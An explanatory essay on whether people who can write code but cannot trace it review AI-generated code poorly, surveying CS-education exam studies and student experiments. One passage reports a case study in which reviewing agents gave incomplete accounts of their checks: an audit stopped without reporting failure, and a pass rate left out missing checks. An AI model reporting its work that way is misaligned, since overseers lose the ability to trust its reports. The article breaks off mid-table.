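# Does the gap between writing code and tracing it predict how well people review AI-generated code?

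## Writing, tracing and reviewing code: the terms and the question

Code review means reading existing code to decide whether it does what it should. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) dates the formal discipline to 1976, when Fagan published a staged inspection process at IBM. Most software teams now want a colleague's approval before accepting a change. For most of that history, reviewers checked code written by other people, but increasingly the author is a language model, a system that has learned from large amounts of text and code to turn a request in ordinary English into a working program.

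Some novice programmers can write a working program but cannot say what a given program will do when it runs. This old observation seems relevant to reviewing AI-generated code. If reading code is a separate skill from writing it, and review is mostly reading, then people with a wide gap between the two skills should be poor reviewers. That inference is plausible, but it skips several steps, and each step has a different kind of evidence.

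Human review matters in late 2026 because people still approve a great deal of code that no person wrote. The Decoder reported Google's figures for how much of its new code is generated by AI and then reviewed by human developers: 75% in spring 2026, up from 25% in October 2024. *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026) describes how one Google team's bottleneck moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. In a vendor-sponsored survey covered in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026), 45% of respondents called review capacity their biggest bottleneck. Some of this code goes into building the next AI systems. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) ask whether people's ability to oversee AI research can keep pace as AI takes over more of it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists as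 a finding that humans remain involved even as parts of that research are automated. Their involvement is a weak safeguard if they cannot tell faulty code from sound code.

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus thinks people mostly cannot review AI-generated code well, and would hand the job to coding agents, which are language models that edit files, run commands and retry until they finish a task. In this view, real scrutiny takes too much effort, so reviewers approve agent-written code because it looks right and the tests pass. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the general tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. This is a position paper with no new experiment, and it keeps human approval for high-risk changes, novel designs and regulated code, where a missed fault does the most harm. Reviewing agents also need checking. Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in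 *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, studied a healthcare platform that an operator without software training built through agents, with other agents reviewing the work. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. Another report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that had produced results, which left missing checks out of the total. This is a single case, but it shows how a person can end up checking the reviewing agents instead of the code.

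### Writing, tracing, explaining and review

A program is a series of instructions. It keeps the values it is working on under names, which programmers call variables.

Writing means producing code that meets a stated requirement. Tracing means working out by hand, step by step, what a program does on a given input. After each instruction, the person tracing updates a record of the program state, which is the set of values that all the variables hold at that moment. To know how an instruction changes the state, a learner needs a notional machine, a simplified picture of the computer for predicting what code will do. A learner with the wrong picture will trace code incorrectly, however carefully they work. *A Plan-Tracing Interface for AI-Supported Algorithm Planning* (2026) cites evidence that novices trace more accurately when they write down the intermediate values.

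Explaining code means stating its overall purpose rather than describing each line. Teachers test this by showing students a short program and asking them to say in plain English what it is for. *Counting the Trees in the Forest* (2025) distinguishes explaining from tracing by level of abstraction, since tracing is about predicting the behaviour of individual lines. A student can trace every line correctly without knowing what the program is for, or guess its purpose from the variable names and still get the trace wrong.

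Review, also called audit, means reading existing code to decide whether it does what it should. A reviewer has to compare the code with its requirement, while tracing or explaining code takes only the code itself. A reviewer can err by judging faulty code to be correct (false acceptance) or by rejecting correct code. A fair test of review has to include correct programs as well as faulty ones, because a reviewer who rejects everything never commits a false acceptance.

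Research summarised in *Automatic Generation of Programming Exercises and Code Explanations using Large Language Models* (2022) suggests that learners generally become competent at tracing code first, then at explaining it, then at writing it. But some novices seem able to write programs they can't trace. *Let's Ask AI About Their Programs* (Lehtinen, Koutcheme and Hellas, 2024) cites earlier findings that novices can write working programs and then fail simple questions about them. Students who repeatedly fail such questions tend to write by tinkering. They change something, run the program and change something else, which can produce a working program without much understanding of it. Exam data is needed to estimate how many students in CS1, the first university programming course, fit this description.

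Exam marking makes the gap between writing and tracing hard to measure. Lehtinen and colleagues note that a wrong answer to a writing question can still earn some points if it resembles a working solution, while markers may score a tracing answer only as right or wrong. A student who scores 60% for writing and 45% for tracing may therefore be equally good at both.

### A function that is wrong only sometimes

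Suppose someone asks a language model for a function that returns the largest number in a list. (A function is a named piece of code that takes an input and returns a result.) The model produces this:

```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

The function sets `best` to 0, then goes through the list one number at a time. If a number is larger than `best`, it becomes the new value of `best`. At the end, the function returns `best`. The table traces the function on two lists, with the program state after each step.

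| Input | Step | `n` | Is `n` larger than `best`? | `best` afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 7, 2] | Start | – | – | 0 |
| | First number | 3 | Yes, 3 > 0 | 3 |
| | Second number | 7 | Yes, 7 > 3 | 7 |
| | Third number | 2 | No, 2 < 7 | 7 |
| | Return | – | – | **7, correct** |
| [-4, -1] | Start | – | – | 0 |
| | First number | -4 | No, -4 < 0 | 0 |
| | Second number | -1 | No, -1 < 0 | 0 |
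| | Return | – | – | **0, should be -1** |

In the list [-4, -1], neither number exceeds the starting value of `best`, so `best` never changes and the function returns a number that is not in the list. Starting `best` at the first number in the list would fix the bug.

Suppose a reviewer traces perfectly but tries only positive numbers. The function correctly returns 7 for [3, 7, 2], 5 for [5] and 20 for [10, 20, 15], so the reviewer accepts it despite the fault. Adding a negative number to a list of positive ones doesn't reveal the fault either, because [-4, 6] correctly gives 6. The function fails only when every number in the list is negative. If a reviewer picked five numbers at random, each equally likely to be negative or positive, the chance of getting such a list would be 1 in 32.

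Tests of tracing do not detect this problem. Lehtinen and colleagues used automatically generated questions about short programs, including how many times a loop runs on a given input and which values a variable takes, in order. For `largest` on [3, 7, 2], the loop runs three times and the variable takes the values 0, 3 and 7. A student could answer both questions correctly and have no reason to suspect a problem, because the examiner chose the input and the student did not have to judge whether the result was the intended one.

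### Four steps to finding a fault

To find the fault in `largest` by tracing, a reviewer has to read the faulty line, choose an input that exposes it, trace the code correctly on that input, and recognise the result as wrong.

The line `best = 0` should be easy to read in a six-line function, but reviewers may face much larger changes. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) describes a senior engineer who must audit 5,000 lines of agent-written code by hand, and calls the work slow, exhausting and error-prone. A reviewer of a change that size may skim past the line or never reach it.

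Computing teachers have begun to study choosing the input as a separate skill. Kumar, Sangeetha and Agarwal (2026), in *Understanding Refute Problem Difficulty for Learners in Indian Computing Education*, investigate exercises that give students buggy code and ask them to show why it is buggy. They list trouble understanding the code among the possible causes of difficulty. Researchers who test language models make a similar distinction. Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, built a benchmark for creating counterexamples because existing benchmarks mostly assessed the ability to produce solutions.

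Tracing may matter to review because a reviewer who has an input still has to work out what the code does with it. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue in *BIGCODEARENA* that judging model-written code by eye requires deliberately simulating its execution, and they cite earlier studies in which people often misjudged correctness without running the code. To address this, they built a platform that runs the code and shows the result. When reviewers can run the code, the computer traces it for them without error, but they still have to choose the inputs.

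A wrong result is easy to recognise when the question is whether -4 or -1 is larger. It is much harder to recognise when the output is a payroll total or a medical schedule and nobody has worked out the right answer beforehand. Software engineers call this the test-oracle problem. Ferris and Bonilla found versions of it in their healthcare case, where monitors confirmed that steps in a backup had taken place but not that a usable backup existed. Programmers can automate part of the judgement with an assertion, a line of code that stops the program if a stated condition is false. An assertion that `best` must be one of the numbers in the list would stop `largest` on [-4, -1] but not on [3, 7, 2].

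Formal proof moves this step from the code to the specification. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* proposes that agents supply a machine-checked proof that their code meets a short formal specification, so that engineers no longer need to inspect how the code works. Someone still has to check that the specification is complete. For example, "no number in the list is larger than the result" is a plausible specification for finding the largest number, but it is incomplete because it doesn't require the result to be in the list. The faulty function satisfies it on every list, including [-4, -1].

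A little arithmetic shows how much tracing can contribute when the other steps are weak. The numbers here are invented. Let a reviewer have a probability of 0.8 of reading the faulty line properly, 0.5 of choosing an exposing input, and 0.9 of recognising a wrong result. If the steps are independent, the chance of finding the fault is the product of all four:

P(find) = P(read) × P(choose) × P(trace) × P(recognise)

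With a tracing accuracy of 0.5, the product is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.18. It rises to 0.32 with a tracing accuracy of 0.9 and to 0.36 with perfect tracing, so even then this reviewer would miss nearly two faults in three.

The result depends heavily on the kind of fault. Researchers often make faulty programs by mutation, which means deliberately putting a small fault, such as a reversed condition, into working code. If the comparison in `largest` is reversed to `n < best`, the function returns 0 for [3, 7, 2]. Almost any list reveals this fault, so the reviewer no longer has trouble choosing an input. The table compares the two faults, again with invented probabilities, and adds a reviewer who rarely reads the right line.

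| Situation | Read | Choose | Recognise | Found, tracing at 0.5 | Found, tracing at 0.9 | Found, perfect tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault shows on few inputs | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Fault shows on almost any input | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Fault shows on few inputs, in a very long change | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

So tracing will tend to look important in an experiment that uses obvious faults in short programs and marginal in one that uses subtle faults in long programs, even with the same participants.

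The assumption that the steps are independent is probably false, because people who trace well are likely to choose inputs well too. If half of a group has a probability of 0.9 of getting through each of those two steps and the other half has 0.1, the average at each step is 0.5. Multiplying the averages gives 0.25, but the share of the group that gets through both steps is 0.41. Tracing may also directly help people choose an input. For example, someone who writes `best = 0` at the top of a trace might wonder what happens if nothing in the list is greater than 0.

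Some reviewers will skip the four steps. *CrossCode* (2023), drawing on research into how programmers understand code, notes that experts rarely process instructions one by one and instead think in familiar chunks that achieve a particular behaviour. "Keep the best value so far" is one such chunk. An experienced programmer may know that starting that value at 0 is a classic mistake, and see the fault without tracing anything. A tracing score could therefore be a weak predictor of how well such a person reviews code.

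### Three claims that sound alike

"People who can't trace code can't review it" could be a statement about groups, about individuals or about causes.

The group claim is that novices, on average, are weak at both tracing and review. To support it, researchers need average scores on both tasks, preferably alongside scores from experienced programmers on the same tasks. The claim can be true whether or not the same novices are weak at both. In a class of 100 where 40 trace well and 40 review well, the two groups could be the same 40 people or have no one in common. If the skills were unrelated, about 16 people would be good at both.

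The individual claim is that a person's tracing score predicts how well they review code. To test it, researchers have to measure both skills in the same people, but a simple correlation is not enough, because students who are quick, diligent or experienced tend to do well on any programming test. Suppose general ability correlates at 0.7 with tracing and at 0.7 with review, and nothing else connects the two. Tracing and review will then correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. That looks impressive, but a test of general ability would predict review better, and adding the tracing score would not improve the prediction.

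So the individual claim needs tracing to predict review after writing skill and general ability are allowed for. In effect, researchers compare people with the same writing score and the same general ability and ask whether the better tracers among them find more faults. The usual tool is a regression, an equation that fits one score from several others:

review = a + b × tracing + c × writing + d × ability + error

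Whether the claim holds depends on b. The gap is the writing score minus the tracing score, and by itself it is a poor measure. A student who scores 90 for writing and 70 for tracing has the same gap as one who scores 40 and 20, but nobody would expect them to review equally well. Once writing skill is in the equation, a wider gap means a lower tracing score. Replacing tracing with the gap then reverses the sign of b and changes nothing else that matters, so b also determines whether the gap predicts review.

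This comparison can still mislead if researchers measure ability crudely. In the invented case above, tracing is linked to review only through general ability. If researchers measured that ability with a short quiz that correlates at 0.8 with true ability, tracing and review would still correlate at about 0.26 after adjusting for the quiz score. They should expect a small remaining correlation when tests are imperfect, whether or not tracing matters.

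The causal claim is that improving a person's tracing improves their code review. To test it, researchers have to teach tracing to a random half of the participants, give the other half the same amount of some other programming practice, and then have everyone review code that is new to them. If the tracing lessons also show students how to pick awkward inputs, that skill could improve review, and the improvement would be wrongly attributed to tracing. A related difficulty arises with visual execution simulation, software that shows a program's state changing step by step or asks the learner to carry out the steps. It might help people find faults while it is on the screen without improving their unaided tracing. Lehtinen and colleagues cite studies in which tracing practice improved code writing, even among students who already traced well, but those studies tested writing rather than review.

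The individual claim could be true and the causal claim false if good tracing and good review are both signs of patience, which a tracing course would not teach. The reverse is also possible. If a group of professionals all trace short programs almost perfectly, their tracing scores barely differ and so cannot predict how well each of them reviews, yet they might all review far worse if they lost the ability to trace.

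## Exam studies: can novices trace what they can write?

Novices can usually trace the kind of code they can write. In exams that tested both skills in the same students, few wrote good code but traced badly, while many traced well but could not yet write code. The gap looks wider when students answer questions about a program they have just got working on a computer, because roughly a third of them get at least one question wrong. None of these studies measured code review, but they are evidence about whether the gap exists, how common it is and whether an exam can measure it.

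### Weak writing, then weak reading

The research began with *A multi-national, multi-institutional study of assessment of programming skills*, in which McCracken, Almstrum and colleagues (2001) asked first-year students at four universities in two countries to write a program. Almost all of them did poorly. The average score was around 20%, according to Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2022) in *Reevaluating the relationship between explaining, tracing, and writing skills in CS1*. McCracken's group suspected that the students were weak at problem-solving and could not break a task into parts, solve the parts and fit them back together.

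A second group, Lister, Adams and colleagues (2004), thought the trouble might start earlier. For *A Multi-National Study of Reading and Tracing Skills in Novice Programmers*, they wrote twelve multiple-choice questions that required no writing. Some asked what a short piece of code would produce. Others described what the code should do, left out part of it and gave four options for the missing part. The group collected answers from 941 students in seven countries, most of them at or near the end of their first semester, and 556 answered all twelve questions. Among those 556, the most common score was 8, but 127 students (23%) scored 4 or less, when guessing would earn about 3. The low-scoring share rises to 29% without the one institution that supplied more than half of the 556.

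One of the twelve questions is especially relevant to review. Its code works backwards through two sorted lists, [1, 2, 4, 7] and [1, 2, 5, 7], and counts the numbers they have in common. There are three, but the loop stops before it reaches the first position, so the correct answer is 2. About 65% of students got this right. In the third quarter of students by total score, about 30% answered 3, and in the bottom quarter more students chose 3 than chose the correct answer. Many of the students who answered 3 had probably worked out what the code was for and answered from that without tracing it, a habit that would lead a reviewer to accept the faulty code.

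Lister and colleagues concluded that many students lacked skills that come before problem-solving, including tracing. But they did not have the same students write programs, so they could not say whether any of the weak tracers wrote code well.

### How much tracing tells about writing

Lopez, Whalley and colleagues (2008), in *Relationships between reading, tracing and writing skills in introductory programming*, analysed the answers to one exam from 38 first-semester Java students, out of a class of 78, who had agreed to the use of their work. They averaged 77% of the marks for tracing code without loops, 48% for tracing loops, 40% for explaining code and 37% for writing it. This matches the usual order of tracing, explaining and writing, which later researchers set out to test.

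One loop-tracing question used the same function as `largest`, with the result starting at 0. Students had to say what it returned for [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and for [20, -10, 6, -2, 0], and they earned 32% of the marks. The correct answers, 5 and 20, are also the largest numbers in the two lists, so even a student with full marks had no reason to notice that the function fails when every number is negative.

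Lopez and colleagues then measured how much of the variance in writing marks, meaning their spread around the average, the other skills accounted for. Loop tracing correlated with writing at 0.63, and squaring that figure gives the share of variance it accounted for, 39%. Explaining accounted for 31%. Together they accounted for 46%, much less than the sum, because students who trace well also tend to explain well. Venables, Tan and Lister, in *A Closer Look at Tracing, Explaining and Code Writing Skills*, ran a similar analysis in 2009 on an exam taken by 32 students at another university. The table splits both sets of results into what each skill adds and what they share.

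| Share of variance in writing marks | 2008 exam, 38 students | 2009 exam, 32 students |
|---|---|---|
| Loop tracing alone | 39% | 50% |
| Explaining alone | 31% | 49% |
| Both together | 46% | 66% |
| Added by tracing when explaining is already known | 15% | 17% |
| Added by explaining when tracing is already known | 7% | 16% |
| Shared by the two | 24% | 33% |

Tracing alone accounted for 39% of the variance in the 2008 exam, but several later papers, including those by Venables and Fowler, quote 15% for tracing alone and 7% for explaining alone. The lower figure makes tracing look like a weak predictor that works only in combination. It also exaggerates the difference between the two exams, because Venables and colleagues compare their 50% for tracing with 15% instead of 39%. With samples this small, the difference between 39% and 50% could easily be chance. A standard confidence interval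 around the 2008 correlation runs from about 0.38 to 0.79, so tracing could account for anywhere from a seventh to three-fifths of the variance.

The 2008 analysis partly adjusted for general ability. Before comparing the skills, Lopez and colleagues subtracted from each mark the part predicted by the student's score on an essay question. One essay is a crude measure of ability, and they acknowledged that it could not capture the full range of personal factors. They also noted that their writing questions mostly required calls to ready-made functions, while the tracing and explaining questions were about loops and conditions. Because the skills correlated despite this difference in content, the researchers wondered whether the link reflected general reasoning more than knowledge of programming.

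Venables and colleagues also found that students who got less than about half of the tracing questions right rarely wrote code well. Above that level, tracing scores predicted writing much less well. Tracing accounted for 50% of the variance in writing across the whole class, but only 23% among students who got at least four of the nine tracing questions right. Among students who got at least half of the six easier tracing questions right, scores on those questions accounted for 6%. Some of this drop is expected, because a correlation shrinks when the sample includes only people with similar scores. But if review has a similar threshold, a tracing test could identify people who are not ready to review without helping to rank those who are.

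### A rough order, but not a ladder

Fowler and colleagues tested the order of skills with far more students. They used marks from four exams in a Python course for students outside technical subjects, with 674 people taking the first exam and 612 the last. The skills were tracing, explaining, writing and putting jumbled lines of code into order. The researchers tried every possible diagram of arrows showing which skills predict which others, and used structural equation modelling to calculate how well each diagram fits the marks. In 151 of the diagrams, writing predicts none of the other skills, as in the 2008 study.

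The diagram based on the 2008 study ranked 112th, 9th, 18th and 125th of the 151 diagrams in the four exams. Some similar diagrams were among the best, but no diagram was among the best for more than one exam. Fowler and colleagues attribute this to how closely the skills are related. Exam marks can show that one skill is a prerequisite for another when the two differ greatly in difficulty, as algebra and calculus do, but these four skills are too close for that. Even with only two skills, a correlation can't show which one helps the other, because "tracing helps writing" and "writing helps tracing" both predict the same correlation.

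Their exams also differed from the earlier ones because students could run code, which would have made ordinary tracing questions too easy. Most of the tracing questions therefore gave an output and asked for an input that would produce it. This is closer to a reviewer's search for an input that exposes a fault, although a reviewer isn't given the output. The tracing scores in this study therefore mix two of the four steps to finding a fault.

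Both 2009 research teams argued that some minimal competence at tracing and explaining comes before systematic code writing, and that the three skills then develop together and strengthen each other. Neither team claimed that students learn the skills in a strict sequence. The larger replication supports their view reasonably well as a description of what most beginners find easier, but it doesn't establish that a student has to master tracing first.

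### Counting the exceptions

People who write code well but trace it badly are exceptions to the usual order. Counting them requires a cross-table of the two skills, because averages and correlations cannot show how many there are. *Further Evidence of a Relationship between Explaining, Tracing and Writing Skills* (Lister, Fidge and Teague, 2009) gives the figures for one, based on 146 Python students. Each student traced three pieces of code and wrote one program to find the elements that occur exactly twice in a list. The table below converts the paper's percentages back into numbers of students.

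| | Wrote a good program | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traced 2 or 3 pieces correctly | 76 | 48 | 124 |
| Traced 0 or 1 correctly | 2 | 20 | 22 |
| Total | 78 | 68 | 146 |

Only 2 of the 78 good writers, about 3%, were weak tracers. If the two skills were unrelated, there would have been about 12. Far more students, 48, traced at least two pieces of code correctly but did not write a good program. The smaller study by Venables and colleagues found a similar pattern. Thirteen students wrote good answers to both loop-writing tasks, and only one of them had traced less than half of the questions correctly.

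The 3% is uncertain because it rests on two cases out of 78, and the true rate could be as high as 9%. It also depends on how weak tracing is defined. If missing even one of the three traces counts, the number of exceptions rises from 2 to 22, or 28% of the good writers, though one slip in an exam is little evidence that someone can't trace. Lister and colleagues also included only students who had done well on three simpler questions, two of which involved tracing code without loops. This excluded anyone who could write a good program but did badly on those questions, so the rate in an ordinary class may be higher.

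The gap may also fade with experience. Fowler and colleagues summarise Harrington and Cheng (2018) as finding that the gaps between tracing and writing had largely disappeared by CS2, the course that usually follows CS1, because students had mastered the fundamentals. Pelchen and colleagues (2020) later suggested that Harrington and Cheng had not made the tracing and writing questions equally difficult. Another possible explanation is that students with serious gaps tend not to reach CS2. Either way, a large gap would be surprising in professional code reviewers, unless they learned to program in a way that let them skip the fundamentals.

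### Questions about a program the student has just written

Exams use code that the student has never seen, so a wrong trace might reflect unfamiliar code more than a gap between skills. A more direct test is to ask students about their own programs once the programs work. Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen (2021), in *Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code*, did this in an online course for working adults in Finland. Some were complete beginners, and others had years of experience in the software industry.

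In the first exercise, students wrote a function that takes a note and a pitch, such as "G" and 4, and returns them joined as "G4". In the second, they had to use one loop inside another to print countdowns for three rockets. In the third, they programmed an on-screen piano that recorded the notes a user clicked. Automated tests checked each program, and students then answered two or three questions about it in their own words.

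Of the 72 students whose function passed every test, 27 (38%) got at least one question wrong. In the rocket exercise, 20 of 66 (30%) did. The table gives the number of wrong answers to each question from students whose programs passed. Only about 28 students got this far in the piano exercise, and they were not typical of the class, since many others had skipped it or run out of time.

| Program | Question | Wrong answers |
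|---|---|---|
| Note function | What are the names of the function's two inputs? | 1 |
| | Where do the input values come from on the test page? | 19 |
| | How does returning a value differ from printing it? | 16 |
| Rocket countdown | What does the outer loop do? | 13 |
| | What does the inner loop do? | 15 |
| Piano | What runs when the page opens? | 10 |
| | What runs when the user clicks a note? | 5 |
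| | How does the program remember the notes? | 2 |

Almost all the students could find the names of the inputs, which only requires looking at the code. They had much more trouble with questions about what happens when the program runs. For example, several said that the inner loop in the rocket program printed "Lift off!", although that line was outside the countdown they had written themselves.

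The failure rate of 30% to 38% is about ten times the 3% from the cross-table, but the two figures measure different things. These questions required an explanation in words, and a student counted as failing after one bad answer. The course was in English, which many of the students did not speak as a first language, so some wrong answers may have been clumsy descriptions of a correct idea. Students also earned the same points whatever they wrote, so they had little reason to take care. Some questions tested terminology as much as understanding, such as one that asked for the difference between returning and printing a value, which students could explain without tracing any code.

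Part of the difference may be real, though. The students in Finland had detailed instructions, example outputs and a computer that ran their code as often as they liked. *Let's Ask Students About Their Programs, Automatically* (Lehtinen, Santos and Sorva, 2021) lists ways in which a student can arrive at working code without understanding it: adapting a half-understood template, tinkering, following hints from an assistant or an automatic marker, or plain copying. Most of these are much harder in a written exam. Lister and colleagues (2009) made a similar point. When students had to wait overnight for a program to run, a careless mistake could lose them a day, so they had to check their code by reading it. Now that they can run a program immediately, students can try to rely on running their code instead of thinking it through. If that is right, the exams undercount people who can write code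 but not trace it, because they take away the computer that such people depend on.

The answers were also somewhat related to later performance. After the note exercise, students with a working program and correct answers earned a median of 98% of the points in the next four chapters, compared with 50% for students with a working program and at least one wrong answer. After the rocket exercise the medians were 86% and 71%, a difference that could be due to chance. Previous programming experience correlated moderately with correct answers, at 0.43, so part of the first result may come from experienced students doing well at everything.

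### Tracing without knowing what the code is for

Students who trace accurately but cannot explain code may matter more for review than those who write without tracing, and there seem to be more of them. *The Neglected Middle Novice Programmer* (Lister, 2007) described these students using results from an exam taken by more than 300 people. Four questions tested tracing, and 208 students (62%) got all four right. Eight more asked students to choose a missing line of code from four options, which required them to know what the code was trying to do. Students had already seen these eight questions in a pool of 30, and they had diagrams of the algorithms during the exam, but 40 of the 208 still scored 5 or less out of 8.

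One of those questions is close to a review task. The code adds a number to a list of fixed size, and the missing line has to detect when the list is already full. A marker value shows where the stored numbers end. Because programmers count positions from 0, the last position in a list of six is 5, and the list is full when the marker is there. Fifteen of the perfect tracers chose a line that checks for position 6, which can never succeed. With that line, the function would work when there was room for another number and crash when there wasn't, so like `largest`, it would fail only sometimes.

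Lister later built these observations into a three-stage theory of how beginners develop, in *On the Cognitive Development of the Novice Programmer* (Lister, 2020). In the first stage, students cannot trace reliably. They may hold misconceptions, such as thinking that `x = y` ties two variables together permanently, or they may write code by ritual, keeping a line because the program stops working without it. In the second, they can trace, but they have no other way to find out what code is for, so they pick some values, trace them through and guess the purpose from the result. In the third, they can reason about code without picking particular values.

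Lister describes an exercise that shows how students at the second stage go wrong. The code sorts the values of three variables, called y1, y2 and y3, from largest to smallest. Students often start with the values 1, 2 and 3, because the names suggest them, and trace correctly to 3, 2, 1. Many then say that the code reverses the values. The second row of this table has a starting order for which sorting and reversing give different results.

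| Starting values | Result if the code reverses them | Result if the code sorts them, largest first |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1, 3, 2 | 3, 2, 1 |

In one recorded session, two students worked on this exercise together. One jumped to the wrong conclusion after the first trace, but the other insisted on a second trace and got the right answer. They traced the code correctly both times, and the first attempt failed because of the input they used. Tracing tests leave out the step of choosing an input. Lister adds that students at this stage repair their own code in a similar way. They patch it to work for the values they have just traced, which may leave the general fault in place.

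A third-stage student would find the fault in `largest` without having to pick an input that exposes it. `best` starts at 0 and can only go up, so the function must be wrong for any list that contains only negative numbers. If Lister is right, how well people review code depends less on how accurately they trace it than on whether they can reason about it without tracing. A tracing test would separate first-stage students from the others, but it would give second-stage and third-stage students the same score.

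The evidence for the stages comes largely from observing individual students. In *Blinded by their Plight*, Teague and Lister (2014) asked students to think aloud as they worked and found some who could trace small pieces of code but not explain them. This is good evidence that such students exist, but it cannot show how common they are or whether everyone passes through the same stages in the same order.

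Lister took the names and structure of the stages from Jean Piaget's theory of child development, and he concedes that this puts many people off. Later research has refuted much of what Piaget wrote about babies, and fixed stages have fallen out of favour. In Lister's version, people show a mixture of stages at any time. The higher stages gradually become more frequent, but people can slip back when they meet something new, such as loops. This is more believable than fixed stages but harder to prove wrong, because almost any mixture of good and bad answers fits. Lister maintains that a short conversation with a student is usually enough to tell which stage dominates. He is also content for readers to keep the three stages and discard Piaget, which seems sensible, since the useful part is the distinction between following code and reasoning about it.

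### What the marks measure

All of these numbers depend on how examiners mark, and giving partial credit only for writing can create a large gap by itself. In an invented example, a writing task and a tracing task each have five steps, and a student has a 0.8 probability of getting each step right, independently of the others. If the marker gives a point for each correct step of the program but gives credit for the trace only when all five steps are right, the student will average 80% for writing and about 33% (0.8⁵) for tracing.

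Real marking schemes have the same feature. In the exam that Venables and colleagues studied, students wrote a program to average a list of numbers. It was marked out of seven, and five points were enough to count as having grasped the problem. A student could forget to handle an empty list and still get five. The tracing questions were marked right or wrong. In the 2009 cross-table, too, a "good" program could contain a minor bug, such as a variable with no starting value, but a student who made a comparable slip in a trace would lose the whole mark. Students know this, and Lister quotes one who said that "you usually get the marks by making the answer look correct", which for a searching problem meant putting down a loop, a list and a condition. But the bias doesn't always favour writing, because most of the tracing questions in these exams were multiple choice, so students could guess.

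The difficulty of the questions is just as much of a problem. In the exam that Lopez and colleagues analysed, students averaged 60% and 32% on the two loop-tracing questions, and 29% and 45% on the two writing questions. An examiner who used only the easier tracing question and the harder writing question would find that the class did 31 points better at tracing. With the other two questions, the same class would do 13 points better at writing. Simon and colleagues argued in 2009 that nobody has a reliable way to measure how hard a reading or writing question is, so researchers cannot simply match the questions for difficulty.

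Memory also affects the two skills differently. A student may write a familiar loop from memory without being able to say how it works. For tracing questions, examiners often use code with no recognisable purpose, as Lister did, so that students cannot remember the answer. This tests tracing more purely, but it means practised patterns can raise a writing score without raising a tracing score. Long traces also strain working memory, so a student who understands every line may still lose track of a value.

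Even with perfect marking, the gap would be a noisy number, because subtracting one score from another removes what they have in common and keeps the errors of both. If the two scores have a similar spread, the standard formula is:

reliability of the gap = (average reliability of the two tests − their correlation) ÷ (1 − their correlation)

The nine tracing questions in the 2009 exam had a reliability of 0.87, which is good for a classroom test, and tracing scores correlated with writing scores at about 0.71. If the writing test was equally reliable, the gap between the two scores would have a reliability of (0.87 − 0.71) ÷ (1 − 0.71), or about 0.55. Nearly half of the variation in the gap across students would be measurement error. With only three tracing questions and one program, as in the cross-table, the reliability would probably be lower. A study that finds no link between the gap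 and how well people review code could therefore have missed a real one.

The last difficulty is establishing cause. Venables and colleagues acknowledged that their data could not rule out the possibility that students who study harder simply get better at everything. They still thought that tracing helps people write, partly because of the threshold in their results and partly because the idea that skills are learned in an order fits what psychologists know about learning in general. But we would also expect a threshold if some students had learned very little of anything by the end of the semester. Fowler and colleagues concluded that more exam correlations would not settle the question of cause, and proposed teaching the skills in different orders to randomly chosen groups. Four skills can be arranged in 24 orders, too many for the sections of one university course, so they suggested using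 a large online course.

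## Experiments in which students judge AI-generated code

Beginners often cannot predict what AI-generated code will do, and they do worse when the code is faulty. It is less clear what this means for review, because students in the experiment that measured tracing most directly did not have to accept or reject anything, and students in a much larger classroom study were shown which programs had failed before they looked for the fault.

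### Tracing code that a model wrote

Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, tested 32 students at Northeastern University who had finished one introductory Python course and no other computing course. Each student did five tasks, for 160 in all. In the first part of a task, the student read a description of a function, with one example, and predicted what the function should return for three inputs. In the second part, the student read code that a language model had generated for the same problem and predicted what it would return for the same inputs, in a different order. Students typed each output rather than picking it from a list. They then saw the right answers and were asked what had happened.

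The model was Code Llama, which newer systems have long since overtaken. The researchers used descriptions written by other students and kept only those from which the model produced working code at least 90% of the time. For each of five problems, they chose eight versions of the code, half of them faulty. The versions also differed in whether they used repetition and whether they had comments, which are explanatory notes that the computer ignores.

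To pass a part, a student had to get all three predictions right. Students passed the first part in 59.3% of tasks and the second in 32.5%. Readers can rebuild the full cross-table from the paper's figures.

| | Predicted what the code returned | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted what it should return | 40 | 55 | 95 |
| Did not | 12 | 53 | 65 |
| Total | 52 | 108 | 160 |

Reviewing code by tracing requires getting both parts right. Students did so in 40 tasks (25%), even though the researchers had chosen the inputs for them. In 65 tasks, the student had misjudged what the function should do on at least one input before the code appeared.

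The marking makes both scores look low, because students had to get every prediction in a task right. They got about 81% of individual predictions right in the first part and about 46% in the second. If the correct 46% had been scattered at random, students would have got all three predictions right in about 10% of tasks. They did so in 32.5%, so they tended to get a program either entirely right or entirely wrong.

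One unreadable line can have that effect. Eighteen of the 32 students said the code used Python features they did not know, and 13 mentioned unfamiliar ready-made functions. Only seven showed difficulty with basics such as how list positions are numbered. The model tended to write the compact code that professionals use, while a first course usually teaches longer forms. These results don't contradict the exam finding that novices can usually trace the kind of code they can write, because a student could trace everything in the course and still be stuck on a model's version of it.

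Zi and colleagues found few differences between students. Those who had programmed before the course got 48% of the code predictions right, against 44% for the others, and how often students used AI for coding made no detectable difference. With 32 people, only large effects would have shown up. Language background mattered, but only for predictions from the descriptions. Students raised without English got 68% of those right, compared with 88% for students raised only in English, yet the two groups did almost equally well on the code (42% and 43%). A reviewer has to both understand the request and trace the code, and these seem to be partly separate problems.

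### One program, two versions

One of the five problems, `reverseWords`, asks for a function that spells each word in a list backwards and then sorts the list alphabetically. One of the model's versions does this. Another does the same but then reverses every word again. The table traces both versions on the list "cat", "dog", "ant".

| Step | Correct version | Faulty version |
|---|---|---|
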